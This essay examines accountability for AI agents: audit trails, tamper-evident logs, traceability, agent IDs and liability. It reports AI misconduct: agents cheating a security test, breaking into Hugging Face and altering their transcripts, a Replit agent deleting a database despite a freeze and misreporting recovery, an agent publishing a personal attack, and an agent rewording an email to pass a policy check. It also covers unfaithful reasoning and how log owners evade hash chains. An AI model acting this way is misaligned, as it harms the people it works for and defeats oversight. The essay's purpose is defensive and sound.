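# Accountability for the Actions of AI Systems: Audit Trails, Traceability and Liability Compared with Safety Engineering

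## What accountability for an AI system's actions consists of

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions through software tools, with little human direction at each step. For example, an agent can write a letter, find the address and send it, whereas a chatbot leaves the sending to a person. The agent takes each action through a tool call, a request to outside software to do something such as run a command or make a payment. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and buy supplies. An agent's mistakes in this work can lose someone money or data, or damage their reputation, before any person has looked at what it did.

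Accountability and safety engineering are the two broad ways to make an AI system's actions trustworthy. Accountability means recording what the system did, tracing it to a person or organisation and making that party answer for it. Safety engineering means building and limiting the system so that harmful actions do not happen, or happen rarely. How far each can be relied on is now a practical question. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* recounts that in July 2026 agents from OpenAI, trying to cheat on a security test, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform.

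Several parties are involved in an agent's actions. The developer trains or builds the AI system. The deployer puts it to work and decides what it may access. The user gives it tasks, and the principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. When a clerk tells the company's agent to order paper, the clerk is the user and the company is both deployer and principal. An injured third party may have agreed to nothing and may not know that an agent was involved. In practice, there are more parties. OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents, depends on the people who write the program, the companies that supply the underlying model, plug-in authors, various platforms and the individual operators. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability at every point in this chain.

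### The basic terms

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of what a system received, decided and did, kept so that others can examine it later. For an agent, it includes at least the agent's instructions, the documents it read, its tool calls and their results. The idea is old. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) relates the word "accountability" to bookkeeping, and to the survey of 1085 in which William I made English landholders render a count of what they possessed. An audit trail gives a later examiner better evidence than memory, but it does not settle who was at fault.

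Traceability is the ability to follow an action back to the system that took it and to the party that answers for it. An action can be traceable to one but not the other. In 2026, an OpenClaw agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. A maintainer rejected the change, and the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. Anyone could see which agent had done it, but not who owned the agent. The maintainer, Shambaugh (2026), described it in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* as an agent "of unknown ownership", and Nguyen and colleagues report that the operator stayed unidentifiable for over a week.

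Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty for it. In negligence, the injured party has to show that the harm came from someone's failure to take reasonable care. Strict liability does not require showing a lack of care. A party accountable for an agent can also lose contracts or customers, but those losses do not compensate the victim.

Safety engineers look for ways a system could cause harm, then design, test and limit it to make that harm unlikely. For an AI agent, this can mean denying it access to accounts it does not need, testing it against hostile inputs, or requiring a person to approve every payment above a certain sum. None of this depends on knowing afterwards who was responsible. But safety engineering and accountability do share some tools, and an investigator may read the same log that set off an alarm months earlier.

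### Accountability as a relation

Bovens defines accountability as a specific social relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist. Bovens narrowed the term because he thought it had become a dustbin for good intentions. People use it for almost anything good about an institution, from openness to courtesy.

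This definition excludes much of what is called accountability. A company that publishes ten thousand pages of logs is transparent, but it has not accounted to anyone unless a particular body examines the logs and can ask about them. Consulting the public beforehand does not count either, because accountability concerns past conduct. Consequences must also be possible. Scholars had disputed whether the definition should include sanctions, and Bovens sided with those who include them. He argued that the possibility of a sanction, even if no one imposes it, distinguishes being held to account from providing information without commitment. He chose the milder word "consequences" partly because an ombudsman often has no power to punish but can still get people redress.

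Bovens also distinguished accountability from control. Control includes every means of directing conduct, such as orders, budgets and rules laid down in advance. Accountability is the part of control that works by making actors explain their conduct to a forum. By that definition, most safety engineering is control without accountability. A spending cap on an agent, for example, works whether or not anyone explains anything. But Bovens admits that the distinction is not sharp, because an actor who expects hard questions later will often change course now. If accountability is to prevent harm by AI systems and not only respond to it afterwards, much of the prevention has to come from that anticipation.

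### Five steps from action to consequence

Bovens wrote about officials and public bodies, where a forum usually starts with a file and at least the name of an organisation. With an AI agent it may have neither. So it makes sense to put two steps in front of his explaining, judging and consequences. This agrees with Olsen's description of accountability, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, which opens with "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". The chain then runs:

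1. Record: someone keeps an account of what the agent received, decided and did.
2. Trace: an investigator follows the action back to the agent, and from the agent to a party that can answer for it.
3. Explain: that party explains and justifies the conduct to a forum that can question it.
4. Judge: the forum measures the conduct against a standard.
5. Impose a consequence: the party bears a cost, or a correction, that changes future conduct.

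The learning required at the end of step 5 goes beyond Bovens's definition, which requires only that the actor may face consequences. He treats learning as one purpose of accountability, alongside democratic control and checking power. For harm by AI systems, learning should be part of the chain, because a firm can treat a fine as a running cost and change nothing, leaving the next victim no better protected.

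Accountability requires all five. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models, has a slightly different list (an actor, a forum, standards, a process and implications), but it also holds that the relation exists only when every element is present.

Without a record of what an AI system did, the rest of accountability is guesswork. Jordi Weinstock, a senior advisor at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, described to Harvard Magazine a person who gives a task to an agent, which divides the work among thousands of subagents. By the end, no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. In the matplotlib affair, the rejected code and the attack were both on public record, but the agent's actions could not be traced to an operator. With no operator to address, some observers treated the agent as a party to the dispute. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter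 of the comments he saw sided with the agent.

Explaining is harder to pin down because one might want either of two things explained. One is why the model produced this output. In the matplotlib case, neither the operator nor the observers could determine that. An AI engineer whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed thought the problem was general, because one can point to line 300 of a file as the cause in ordinary software but not in a probabilistic system. The other is why the responsible party set things up as it did. A deployer can explain why it gave an agent a publishing account even when nobody can explain the sentence the agent then published, so a forum can reasonably insist on this kind of explanation. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) calls this answerability and distinguishes it from blame. The principal owes reasons for what she set the agent to do. She may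 justify the conduct by showing that nothing was wrong with it, or excuse it by granting the fault but showing that she is not to blame for it. If she can do neither, she is open to blame.

The case of New York City's chatbot MyCity got as far as the fourth step. The chatbot told business owners that they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips and fire employees for reporting sexual harassment. Anyone could read its answers, and the city plainly operated it, but the matter never reached a court and was judged only by the public. Bovens would count the press as an informal forum, so the step was weak rather than absent, though a newspaper cannot order anyone to pay compensation.

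Consequences can also fall on the wrong person. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "nominal responsibility" for arrangements in which somebody answers for a system on paper but has no authority to intervene in it. Punishing that person does not change how the system runs.

### Who can stand in the actor's place

An AI agent is hard to hold accountable for its own actions. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies a definition much like Bovens's to AI and concludes that in too many cases we cannot question it or enter into a discussion with it, "let alone sanction it". Questioning has become easier because an agent will now produce a fluent account of its conduct on request, though the account may not be true. The main obstacle is sanction, because nobody can sue, fine or jail a piece of software, and *No One to Blame* argues that software cannot take a punishment to heart. One of the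 experts interviewed there compared it to a dog, whose owner you sue if it bites you. A developer can change a model's future conduct by retraining it or switching it off, but this is a repair rather than a sanction, and a person or company has to decide on it.

Nguyen and colleagues go further, arguing that some configurations of actors, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable for as long as they last, regardless of effort. From 15 papers and 27 interviews they derived 20 such conditions, and they found 17 of them in the OpenClaw case. The count is less alarming than it sounds because it rests on three public sources about one program, and several of the conditions, such as many contributors, unclear rules and pressure for profit, are common wherever firms sell complicated products. But they are right on the narrower point that the rest of the chain cannot work without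 a person or organisation in the actor's place.

### The responsibility gap

Even if investigators have found the developer and the deployer, and both have explained themselves, it would still be unjust to blame either, according to a well-known argument. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. It specifies how the machine will behave, and so passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. If the machine departs from the specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer.

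A learning machine upsets this, because it changes its own rules while in use. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift in an office tower that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses a meeting, at considerable financial cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift had learnt by then. Nor is the error a flaw that better workmanship would remove, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Nobody had enough control to be fairly to blame. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face a gap that the traditional ways of ascribing responsibility cannot bridge. (The model behind a present-day agent has usually finished its training before anyone deploys it, so the lift is not an exact likeness, but the argument needs only that nobody can predict the particular action.)

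This problem differs from being unable to find the culprit. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (Lauwaert and Oimann, 2025) gives the example of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. Someone had left doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the designers had made mistakes. Many people were responsible, and the difficulty lay in working out how much responsibility each of them bore. A good audit trail would help with that. It would not help in the case of the lift if Matthias is right, because even a perfect investigation would find nobody responsible.

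Lauwaert and Oimann think Matthias is wrong. Their counterexample is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She had no control of the car during the seizure, yet most people would hold her responsible, because she knew of the risk, weighed it and drove. Someone who deploys an autonomous system is in the same position, because they know what kinds of accident it can cause, though not when or where. The two sides disagree about how precisely someone must foresee a harm to be responsible for it. Matthias considers statistical foresight but rejects it, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best is no guarantee against errors and so does not help decide who is responsible. Lauwaert and Oimann think it is enough to foresee the general kind of harm. Their view seems better for most commercial agents, whose deployers know that the agents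 make mistakes. But Lauwaert and Oimann concede that a gap in responsibility may remain where the consequences are unforeseeable.

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but legislators and courts can decide who pays for harm caused by a machine without finding anyone blameworthy, much as an employer pays for an employee's mistakes. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that compensation law already has such mechanisms for complicated cases. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) observes that under the employer's rule, a company could not escape liability by citing its AI system's "autonomy". Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that the choice of who bears the duty should depend on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it, because if it depended on culpability, everyone involved could avoid responsibility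 by pointing to the agent's independence.

Philosophers call relying on a legal convention about who pays "techno-legal solutionism", and *The Start Button Problem* (2025) agrees with them that it often avoids the core of the matter. That criticism is fair but limited. In another of Matthias's examples, a robot dog teaches itself to gallop to save its battery and runs into a small child. The child's parents may want someone to have been in the wrong, as well as compensation. But compensating them and creating an incentive to build a safer dog don't require anyone to be at fault, as long as whoever pays can help prevent the next accident.

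### The purchasing agent

A hypothetical but ordinary case involves most of these parties. A manufacturing company uses an AI agent for its purchasing. An outside developer built the agent, and the company deployed it and gave it access to the company's e-mail and bank account. The agent reads incoming invoices, checks them against orders and pays them without an employee approving the payment first.

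An invoice arrives that appears to come from a regular supplier. The goods and the amount match a real order, but a fraudster has replaced the account number with their own and added a note that the supplier has changed banks. The agent reads the invoice and pays 40,000 euros into the fraudster's account. By the time the real supplier asks for its money two weeks later, the fraudster has emptied the account.

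## What an audit trail records and how alterations are detected

After the fraud, the manufacturing company's bank statement shows an amount, a date and an account number. It does not show whether the agent misread the invoice, broke a rule or did what its instructions allowed, which affects who should answer for the loss. If the model failed at a task the developer had advertised, the developer owes an explanation. If nobody had told the agent how to handle new bank details, the deployer owes one. To find out what happened, the company needs to know what information the agent had when it paid.

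### What one entry contains

A record of the payment has to include the agent's instruction, because the same payment was correct under "pay every invoice that matches an order" but a breach under "hold any invoice with new bank details". The record also has to include the documents the agent read, in the versions it read. A link is a poor substitute, since a shared file may have changed by the time an investigator opens it. The record must also include the model and configuration in use at the time. Developers replace models and deployers edit standing instructions, so a company that checks its settings two weeks later may be looking at different ones.

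An audit trail needs to record the exact parameters of each tool call. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data returned, so an auditor cannot reconstruct what happened. In the invoice fraud, an entry reading "payment sent, 14:02" would be just as useless, because it omits the account number, which is what the dispute is about.

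The bank's reply matters too, because a requested payment may not go through. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) studied 45 real sessions of coding agents on one developer's workstation and found that 40 of 3,548 file-edit requests never succeeded. A recorder that noted only the requests would have listed all 40 as changes.

If an employee had approved the payment, the entry would need to show what she approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) lists as one condition for a successful audit that an approval be bound to the exact arguments of the action. An employee who clicks "approve" under "Pay Northern Paper 40,000 euros" has not approved the account number if she was never shown it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) therefore store the approver's identity, the time and the text on her screen, and recommend a cryptographic signature that ties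 her to that one action.

For the fraudulent payment, an entry might look like this, with all values invented:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 20,418; 14 September 2026, 14:02:07 |
| Identity | Purchasing agent 3, acting for the company, payment credential P-12 |
| Model and configuration | Model version 5.2; configuration of 9 September |
| Instruction | "Pay invoices that match an open order" |
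| Documents read | E-mail 8841, invoice 2207 and order 7731, with a stored copy of each |
| Rule check | Amount below the limit of 50,000 euros: allowed |
| Human approval | None required |
| Tool call | Send 40,000.00 euros to account ending 4471, payee "Northern Paper" |
| Result | Bank accepted the payment, reference 90315 |
| Link to previous entry | a41f |

An investigator can compare the account number with the one in the supplier's file. She can also see that the payment passed the only rule that applied to it, and that nobody had to approve it. Based on this record, the company's rules look at least as much at fault as the agent.

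One entry per action is rarely enough, though. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, places the recorder at three points around each action: before it, after it and whenever it produces an error. The entry made beforehand survives if the system crashes halfway through a payment. The error entry can change how later entries should be read. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that rewrites an e-mail after a policy check blocks it, and gets the new version through. Similarly, a bank might refuse a payment because the payee's name does not match the account, and a second attempt under a different name might succeed. If the log contained only the successful attempt, the payment would look routine.

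Nian and colleagues prove that if deciding whether an agent kept a rule requires some field, and no relevant entry contains that field, the question cannot be decided from the record, however long it is. Suppose the company forbids payments to accounts it has had on file for less than 30 days. If the recorder never stores the date on which an account was added, no number of entries will show whether the agent obeyed. The company therefore has to choose its rules before it chooses its log fields.

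### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

Letting the agent write its own log is the easiest design but also the weakest, because anything that misleads the agent can also corrupt the log. The fraudster's note about a new bank was only text, and the agent acted on it. The same note could have told the agent to record the account as verified and delete the e-mail. Agents can also corrupt their records without an outside attacker, as those involved in the Hugging Face break-in did when they altered their own transcripts.

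*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the recorder on a separate machine that the agent has no credentials for. The agent must send each tool call to this machine, which checks who the agent is acting for and whether the rules allow the call, logs its decision, and only then returns permission or refusal. The agent cannot read or edit the rules or the log.

This works only if the agent has no other way to act. Kodathala tested two agent programs with their built-in tools for files, web access and commands switched on, and the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never contacted the separate machine. Keeping the bank password on the recorder's side, and off the agent's computer, prevents the purchasing agent from making a payment that bypasses the log.

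Someone still administers the recorder. Zhang (2026) built a similar system for agents on personal computers and states in *Right to History* that it protects the log against the agent but not against a person with full control of the machine. In a dispute over the 40,000 euros, that person probably works for the company, which has an interest in the outcome.

### Why running the agent again may not settle it

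A company that has kept the model version and the inputs cannot reliably learn the rest by repeating the run. Models normally choose each next piece of text by drawing from a probability distribution, so the same starting state can lead to quite different tool calls, as Mostafavi (2026) notes in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*. The agent's surroundings will also have changed. By the time anyone investigates, the mailbox contains the real supplier's complaint, and a careless rerun would let the agent read it.

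Repeated runs can still help establish whether someone took reasonable care. In *CredLeakBench* (2026), which tests whether agents leak passwords and similar secrets, individual transcripts may vary between runs because commercial model services do not always return identical output, but the overall rates of leakage stay stable. The company could likewise present the fraudulent invoice to a copy of its system 200 times. If the agent pays 190 times, an ordinary test before deployment would probably have exposed the weakness. If it pays twice, the company has a better case that it could not easily have known. The company still needs the original record to show what happened on 14 September.

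(Some logging software offers "replay" in another sense. Khan and K S processed a log of 42,398 events twice and got identical results, but their program was rereading the log. It was not asking the model to decide again.)

### How a chain of hashes exposes a change

Suppose a manager at the company waived the usual telephone check on new bank details. He now wants the log to show that the accounts department approved the payment, and he can edit the log. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect such an edit, even if they cannot prevent it.

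The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number, 32 bytes long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, so a hash can be used to identify a file's exact contents.

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Here are three entries, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

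| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads invoice 2207 | none | a41f |
| 2 | Agent pays 40,000 euros, no approval required | a41f | 7c02 |
| 3 | Agent marks invoice 2207 as paid | 7c02 | e95b |

The manager changes entry 2 to "approved by accounts". The entry's hash is now 31d8, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, 7c02. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch.

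A manager who understands the system will also change the 7c02 in entry 3 to 31d8, which changes that entry's own hash from e95b to, say, 0b6e. In a longer log he would have to recompute every later hash as well, but this takes a computer almost no time. Khan and K S verified their whole chain of 42,398 events in about a third of a second, and recomputing it is not much harder. The rewritten chain is consistent, so the change can be detected only if someone he does not control has a copy of the old final hash, e95b. Without such a copy, the chain protects against accidents and clumsy edits but not against the person who runs the log.

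Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a related weakness by altering entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 synthetic events and, separately, deleting entries at the same positions. In both tests, the hash chain alone revealed nine of the ten changes. It missed the change to the last entry because no later entry contained that entry's hash. This is a problem after an incident, when the most recent entries are often the ones in dispute.

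### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

A hash chain is also a clumsy way to prove that one entry belongs to a log. To show a court that entry 20,418 is in a log of a million entries, the company would have to hand over every later entry up to the trusted final hash, most of which would concern other suppliers.

A Merkle tree arranges the hashes differently. For eight entries, it starts with eight hashes, one per entry. These are joined in pairs, 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on, and each pair is hashed, which leaves four hashes. Repeating this gives two hashes and then one, the root, which changes if any entry changes.

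The company can prove that entry 3 is in the tree without revealing the content of the other seven entries. It supplies entry 3 and three hashes: those of entry 4, the pair 1–2 and the group 5–8. The court's expert hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4, then with that of the pair 1–2, and then with that of the group 5–8. If the final hash equals the root she already trusts, entry 3 was in the log in exactly this form.

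Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. Eight entries need three hashes because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and a million entries need 20 because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof for a million-entry log takes 640 bytes. Zhang's system matches this formula, with proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, at 10,000 entries.

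A similar calculation, called a consistency proof, shows that an older log is the unchanged beginning of a newer one. An auditor who kept Monday's root can therefore check on Friday that nobody has rewritten Monday's entries, without storing the entries herself. This technique is already used in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine sites. According to Zhang, it covers billions of certificates.

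### Signatures and outside witnesses

Both structures depend on somebody having the right final hash or root. To help establish whose it is, the company's recorder adds a digital signature to each root using a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that root and that nobody has changed it since. This makes it hard for the company to deny that a log it handed over is its own.

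But the company holds the signing key, so it can edit the log and sign the edited version. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proposes testing auditors' methods against this kind of tampering, in which someone deletes records and signs the shortened log again. Nian and colleagues rank signed records as the strongest of their four levels of integrity, above hash chains, append-only logs and no protection. That ranking makes sense against an intruder who lacks the key, but it overstates the protection when the suspect is the key's owner.

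The remedy is an outside witness that receives each root soon after the recorder computes it. The witness can be an auditor, a commercial timestamping service or a public log. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared such options with publishing roots on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain jointly. They tested whether an operator could keep two different histories and show each to a different party. Hashes and trees alone exposed none of the ten attempts, because each history was internally consistent, but publishing the roots exposed all ten.

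They argue for the blockchain because parties who have never agreed on a trusted intermediary can still check the record. That may matter when two companies' agents deal with each other for the first time. The manufacturing company and its supplier could instead name an auditor in their contract, and the researchers concede that a timestamping service or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler if the parties have already agreed on one. Cost isn't much of an objection either way. They estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost 2.30 dollars on a low-cost network and 6,885 dollars on Ethereum's main network.

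The time between deliveries to the witness matters more. At one event per second and 100 events per batch, an intruder can rewrite up to 100 seconds of unwitnessed entries. A company could also delay sending roots to give itself time to alter entries, so someone has to notice when an expected root does not arrive.

### What an intact log cannot establish

If every hash matches and the witness confirms the root, the court knows that nobody has changed the recorded entries since the witness received the root. This doesn't show that the entries were true when they were recorded. The invoice in the company's log is an exact copy of a forged invoice. If the agent had reported "supplier confirmed by telephone" when nobody had made a call, the hash of that entry would still match. An intruder who takes over the recorder can write any entries from then on, and they will fit the chain.

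The hashes also do not show that the log is complete, because an action that never reached the recorder leaves no broken link. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals. They note that a missing batch leaves a detectable gap, but nobody can tell from the log alone whether someone suppressed an event before its batch closed. As future work, they suggest running the recorder on hardware that can prove which program it is running, which would make omissions harder but not impossible.

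Payments can be checked with less effort against the bank's records, which neither the agent nor the company can edit. A payment on the bank statement without a log entry shows that something bypassed the recorder, while a log entry without a matching payment shows that the log is wrong. *CredLeakBench* applies the same principle to its tests by taking outcomes from a log of network traffic, never from the agent's own account. The method works less well for actions that leave no trace with a third party, such as reading a confidential file.

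### The agent's own account as evidence

Investigators who ask an agent what happened may get a wrong answer. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the production database of a project that Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building with it, even though he had ordered a freeze on changes. By Lemkin's account, the agent then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked. The agent also wrote that it had panicked, a claim about its motives that no record of commands could confirm.

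Bindschaedler and colleagues use the deletion to illustrate that an inquiry has to establish which command ran, which safeguard checked it and whether a human approved it. The agent's statements don't help establish any of this unless other evidence supports them, because they can be false about simple facts. If Lemkin had believed them, he could have lost his data a second time.

Agents also misstate smaller things in routine work. Khan and K S examined 322 to-do items that coding agents had marked "completed" after editing files, and for 186 of them (57.8 per cent) found no test or other check between the edit and the claim of completion. The work may well have been fine in many of these cases, but nothing beyond the agent's claim confirmed it. The data come from one developer's machine, and the researchers' rules for recognising checks were sometimes wrong, so the exact percentage should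 not carry much weight.

The chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes out before it acts, looks more promising because it is written before anyone questions the decision. If the purchasing agent wrote "the bank details have changed, but the note explains why" and then paid, the company would learn that the agent had noticed the change. It is less clear how far such text reflects what drove the decision.

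Researchers usually test this by planting a hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the model first answers a multiple-choice question normally. The experimenters then ask the question again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a different option, which they pick at random. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the professor's answer. Since only the hint has changed, it presumably caused the switch, so the experimenters look for any sign of it in the reasoning. If the model gives unrelated reasons for its new answer, the usual test counts the reasoning as unfaithful.

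*Lie to Me* (2026) applied hint tests to reasoning models whose developers publish the model files, to see whether the low rates found earlier in proprietary models also occurred there. They did, though the results depended heavily on the kind of hint:

| Type of hint | Share of faithful reasoning |
|---|---|
| Consistency with an earlier answer | 35.5% |
| Expert opinion (sycophancy) | 53.9% |
| Metadata | 69.9% |
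| Information about the grader | 77.7% |
| Unethically obtained information | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged hints that involved breaking a rule far more often than hints that appealed to authority or habit, although the researchers had expected the metadata and grader hints to score lowest. In the invoice case, a supplier's note about a new bank is more like an expert's opinion than a stolen answer key, so an agent swayed by it might well give only the matching order and amount as its reasons.

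*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* criticizes the test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A short explanation leaves out many real influences, as human explanations do. A model can also mention a hint that made no difference to its reasoning. Searching the text for particular words is therefore a rough measure of faithfulness. The test's multiple-choice questions are also very different from a purchasing agent's work, where a decision may follow dozens of tool calls. These criticisms weaken the percentages but do little to restore the chain of thought's value as evidence, because an investigator also has only the text and needs to know what it means when the text doesn't mention an influence.

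Newer models' reasoning may not be easier to audit. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable, meaning a reader is less likely to notice misconduct in it.

Designers of audit trails disagree about whether to keep the agent's reasoning. Yu includes it so that a reviewer can see why the agent acted. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out, arguing that its form varies between models and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual-property problems, and that developers may forbid customers to log it. It seems better for a company to keep the reasoning where the contract allows and treat it as a lead. If the reasoning mentions changed bank details, the investigator knows where to look next, but the absence of such a mention does not show that the agent failed to notice the change.

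### Volume, review time and secrets

Sealing a log adds very little delay or storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system adds a median of 48 millionths of a second per event and uses 512 bytes of storage, measured mostly on synthetic workloads. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 thousandths of a second for a program that also checks each tool call against policy before allowing it. A language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so no user would notice either delay.

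The content takes up more room. In *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026), detailed traces of agent requests averaged 4.6 megabytes each, and the largest exceeded 27 megabytes. A company handling 10,000 such requests a day would accumulate 46 gigabytes of traces daily, or about 17 terabytes a year. Khan and K S reduced their log to 20 per cent of the size of the original transcripts, partly by leaving out messages, commands and file contents. Such a log can show which session changed a file, but it would not be enough to resolve a dispute over an account number.

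Truncating the history also loses data. In the same 45 sessions, a tool that reloaded only about the first two megabytes of each transcript would have missed 48.1 per cent of the data, because six long sessions contained so much of it.

Investigators also have to find the relevant records in the log. Khan and K S collected transcripts containing 102,233 records from about five months of one developer's work. At ten seconds a record, reading them all would take 284 hours, or seven working weeks, so in practice people search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in synthetic logs and searched for the relevant safeguard check. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of labelled fields returned only the correct one. They wrote both the failures and the queries themselves, so an investigator facing an unfamiliar incident should expect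 a smaller benefit, but separate fields for rule checks and approvals do save time.

Detailed logs also attract thieves. Khan and K S found strings resembling passwords or access keys in 1,326 records, spread over 16 of the 45 sessions. Humans had typed only 44 of these records. The rest were the agents' own messages and the parameters of their tool calls, because agents repeat secrets they have seen and pass them into commands. *AgentLeak* (2026) tested five models and found sensitive data in internal logs in more than 60 per cent of scenarios, but almost none in the models' answers to users. A company that checks only what its agent tells customers would miss the sensitive data in its logs.

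Logging can leak secrets to the agent too. Chen, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 add-ons for agents and attributed 73.5 per cent of the vulnerabilities they found to debug logging. Programmers print a password to the screen while testing, which is a minor flaw in ordinary software. Agent programs, however, feed that output back into the model's context, and the agent can then repeat the password elsewhere.

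The obvious precaution is to remove secrets before the recorder writes anything. Khan and K S did this, and a search of the resulting log found none. Removing passwords loses little evidence. Personal and financial details are harder to leave out, because a filter that masks bank account numbers would also erase the most important fact about the fraudulent payment. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead encrypt the content of each event under its own key and store the encrypted content separately from the hashes. The company can then give an auditor the keys to only three events out of a thousand. This protection depends on a cooperative audit, because a court that compels the company to hand over the key for a whole batch can read everything in it.

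Encryption also allows a company to delete personal data without breaking the chain. Kodathala's system clears the encrypted content but keeps the row and its hash, so the remaining entries can still be verified. Whether this satisfies data-protection law depends on the jurisdiction and on what the leftover details reveal, and rules on how long companies must keep logs may forbid early deletion. The company should also be sure that no dispute over the invoice is still coming, because once the content is destroyed, the hash proves only that an entry existed.

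## Tracing an action to a system and a responsible party

The manufacturing company's log lists the payment under "Purchasing agent 3", but the bank can see only the payment request and the credential that came with it. If the payment turns out to be wrong, the bank will want to know which system sent the request, on whose authority, and who is responsible for it.

Knowing one of these doesn't settle the others. In the matplotlib affair, people knew which agent had acted but not who owned it. In the invoice fraud, the company and the developer might agree that Purchasing agent 3 made the payment and had the company's authority to pay invoices, but still dispute who bears the loss. Technical measures can identify a system and record its authority, but responsibility depends on law and contracts, though an investigator first needs the name of someone to approach.

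### Identifying the system that acted

Two companies can each have a "Purchasing agent 3", so a name alone is not enough to identify an agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for agent identity, requires every agent in a given domain to have the identifying attribute, with a value that no other agent there shares. The company's label meets this test within the company, but not at a bank that deals with both companies' agents.

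It is also unclear what counts as one agent. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that anyone with a model's files can run many copies at once, and that an agent may remember nothing from one session to the next. Thousands of customers may be using the same model at the same time, each with different instructions. Naming the model therefore doesn't identify which agent acted, just as "a Boeing 747" doesn't identify which aircraft crashed.

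*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) attaches an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. The ID contains a unique identifier that combines a code for the system with a code for the instance. It also contains or links to attributes such as the system's documentation, a record of earlier incidents, and the IDs of any agents that the instance created or that created it. The paper compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that aircraft's maintenance and incident history.

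The links between agents and their sub-agents matter most for tracing. In one of the paper's scenarios, a fraudster's agent creates sub-agents at several deployers to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the deployers and follow the links back to the original agent and its user. According to the paper, the police could probably find the fraudster anyway through IP addresses, the numbers that locate computers on the internet, so the IDs might only save time. A user can also break the links by copying the text of one session into a new one by hand.

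An ID is good evidence only if nobody can forge it. An attacker might change an ID on its way to the recipient, invent one and attribute it to a real deployer, or attach someone's genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections prevent changes in transit, and a deployer's digital signature exposes invented IDs. To stop people from reusing genuine ones, the deployer has to bind the ID cryptographically to the agent's outputs.

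Even a genuine ID can contain wrong information. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, the document that describes the model and its risks. An ID also does not make an agent's behaviour predictable. A bank that recognises Purchasing agent 3 knows whom to ask about a bad payment, but it cannot be sure that the agent's payments are good.

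### Signed requests to websites

Websites need to identify visiting agents too. A program that visits a website normally sends a line of text describing itself, but it can put anything there. The site can also check the IP address, but many agents run on rented cloud computers, so the address may point to the cloud company. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes that agents sign their requests instead.

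The agent signs each request with a secret key and includes a web address where its operator publishes the matching public key. The site fetches the public key from that address and uses it to check the signature. The site can also recognise the address on later visits, even if the operator has since replaced the keys.

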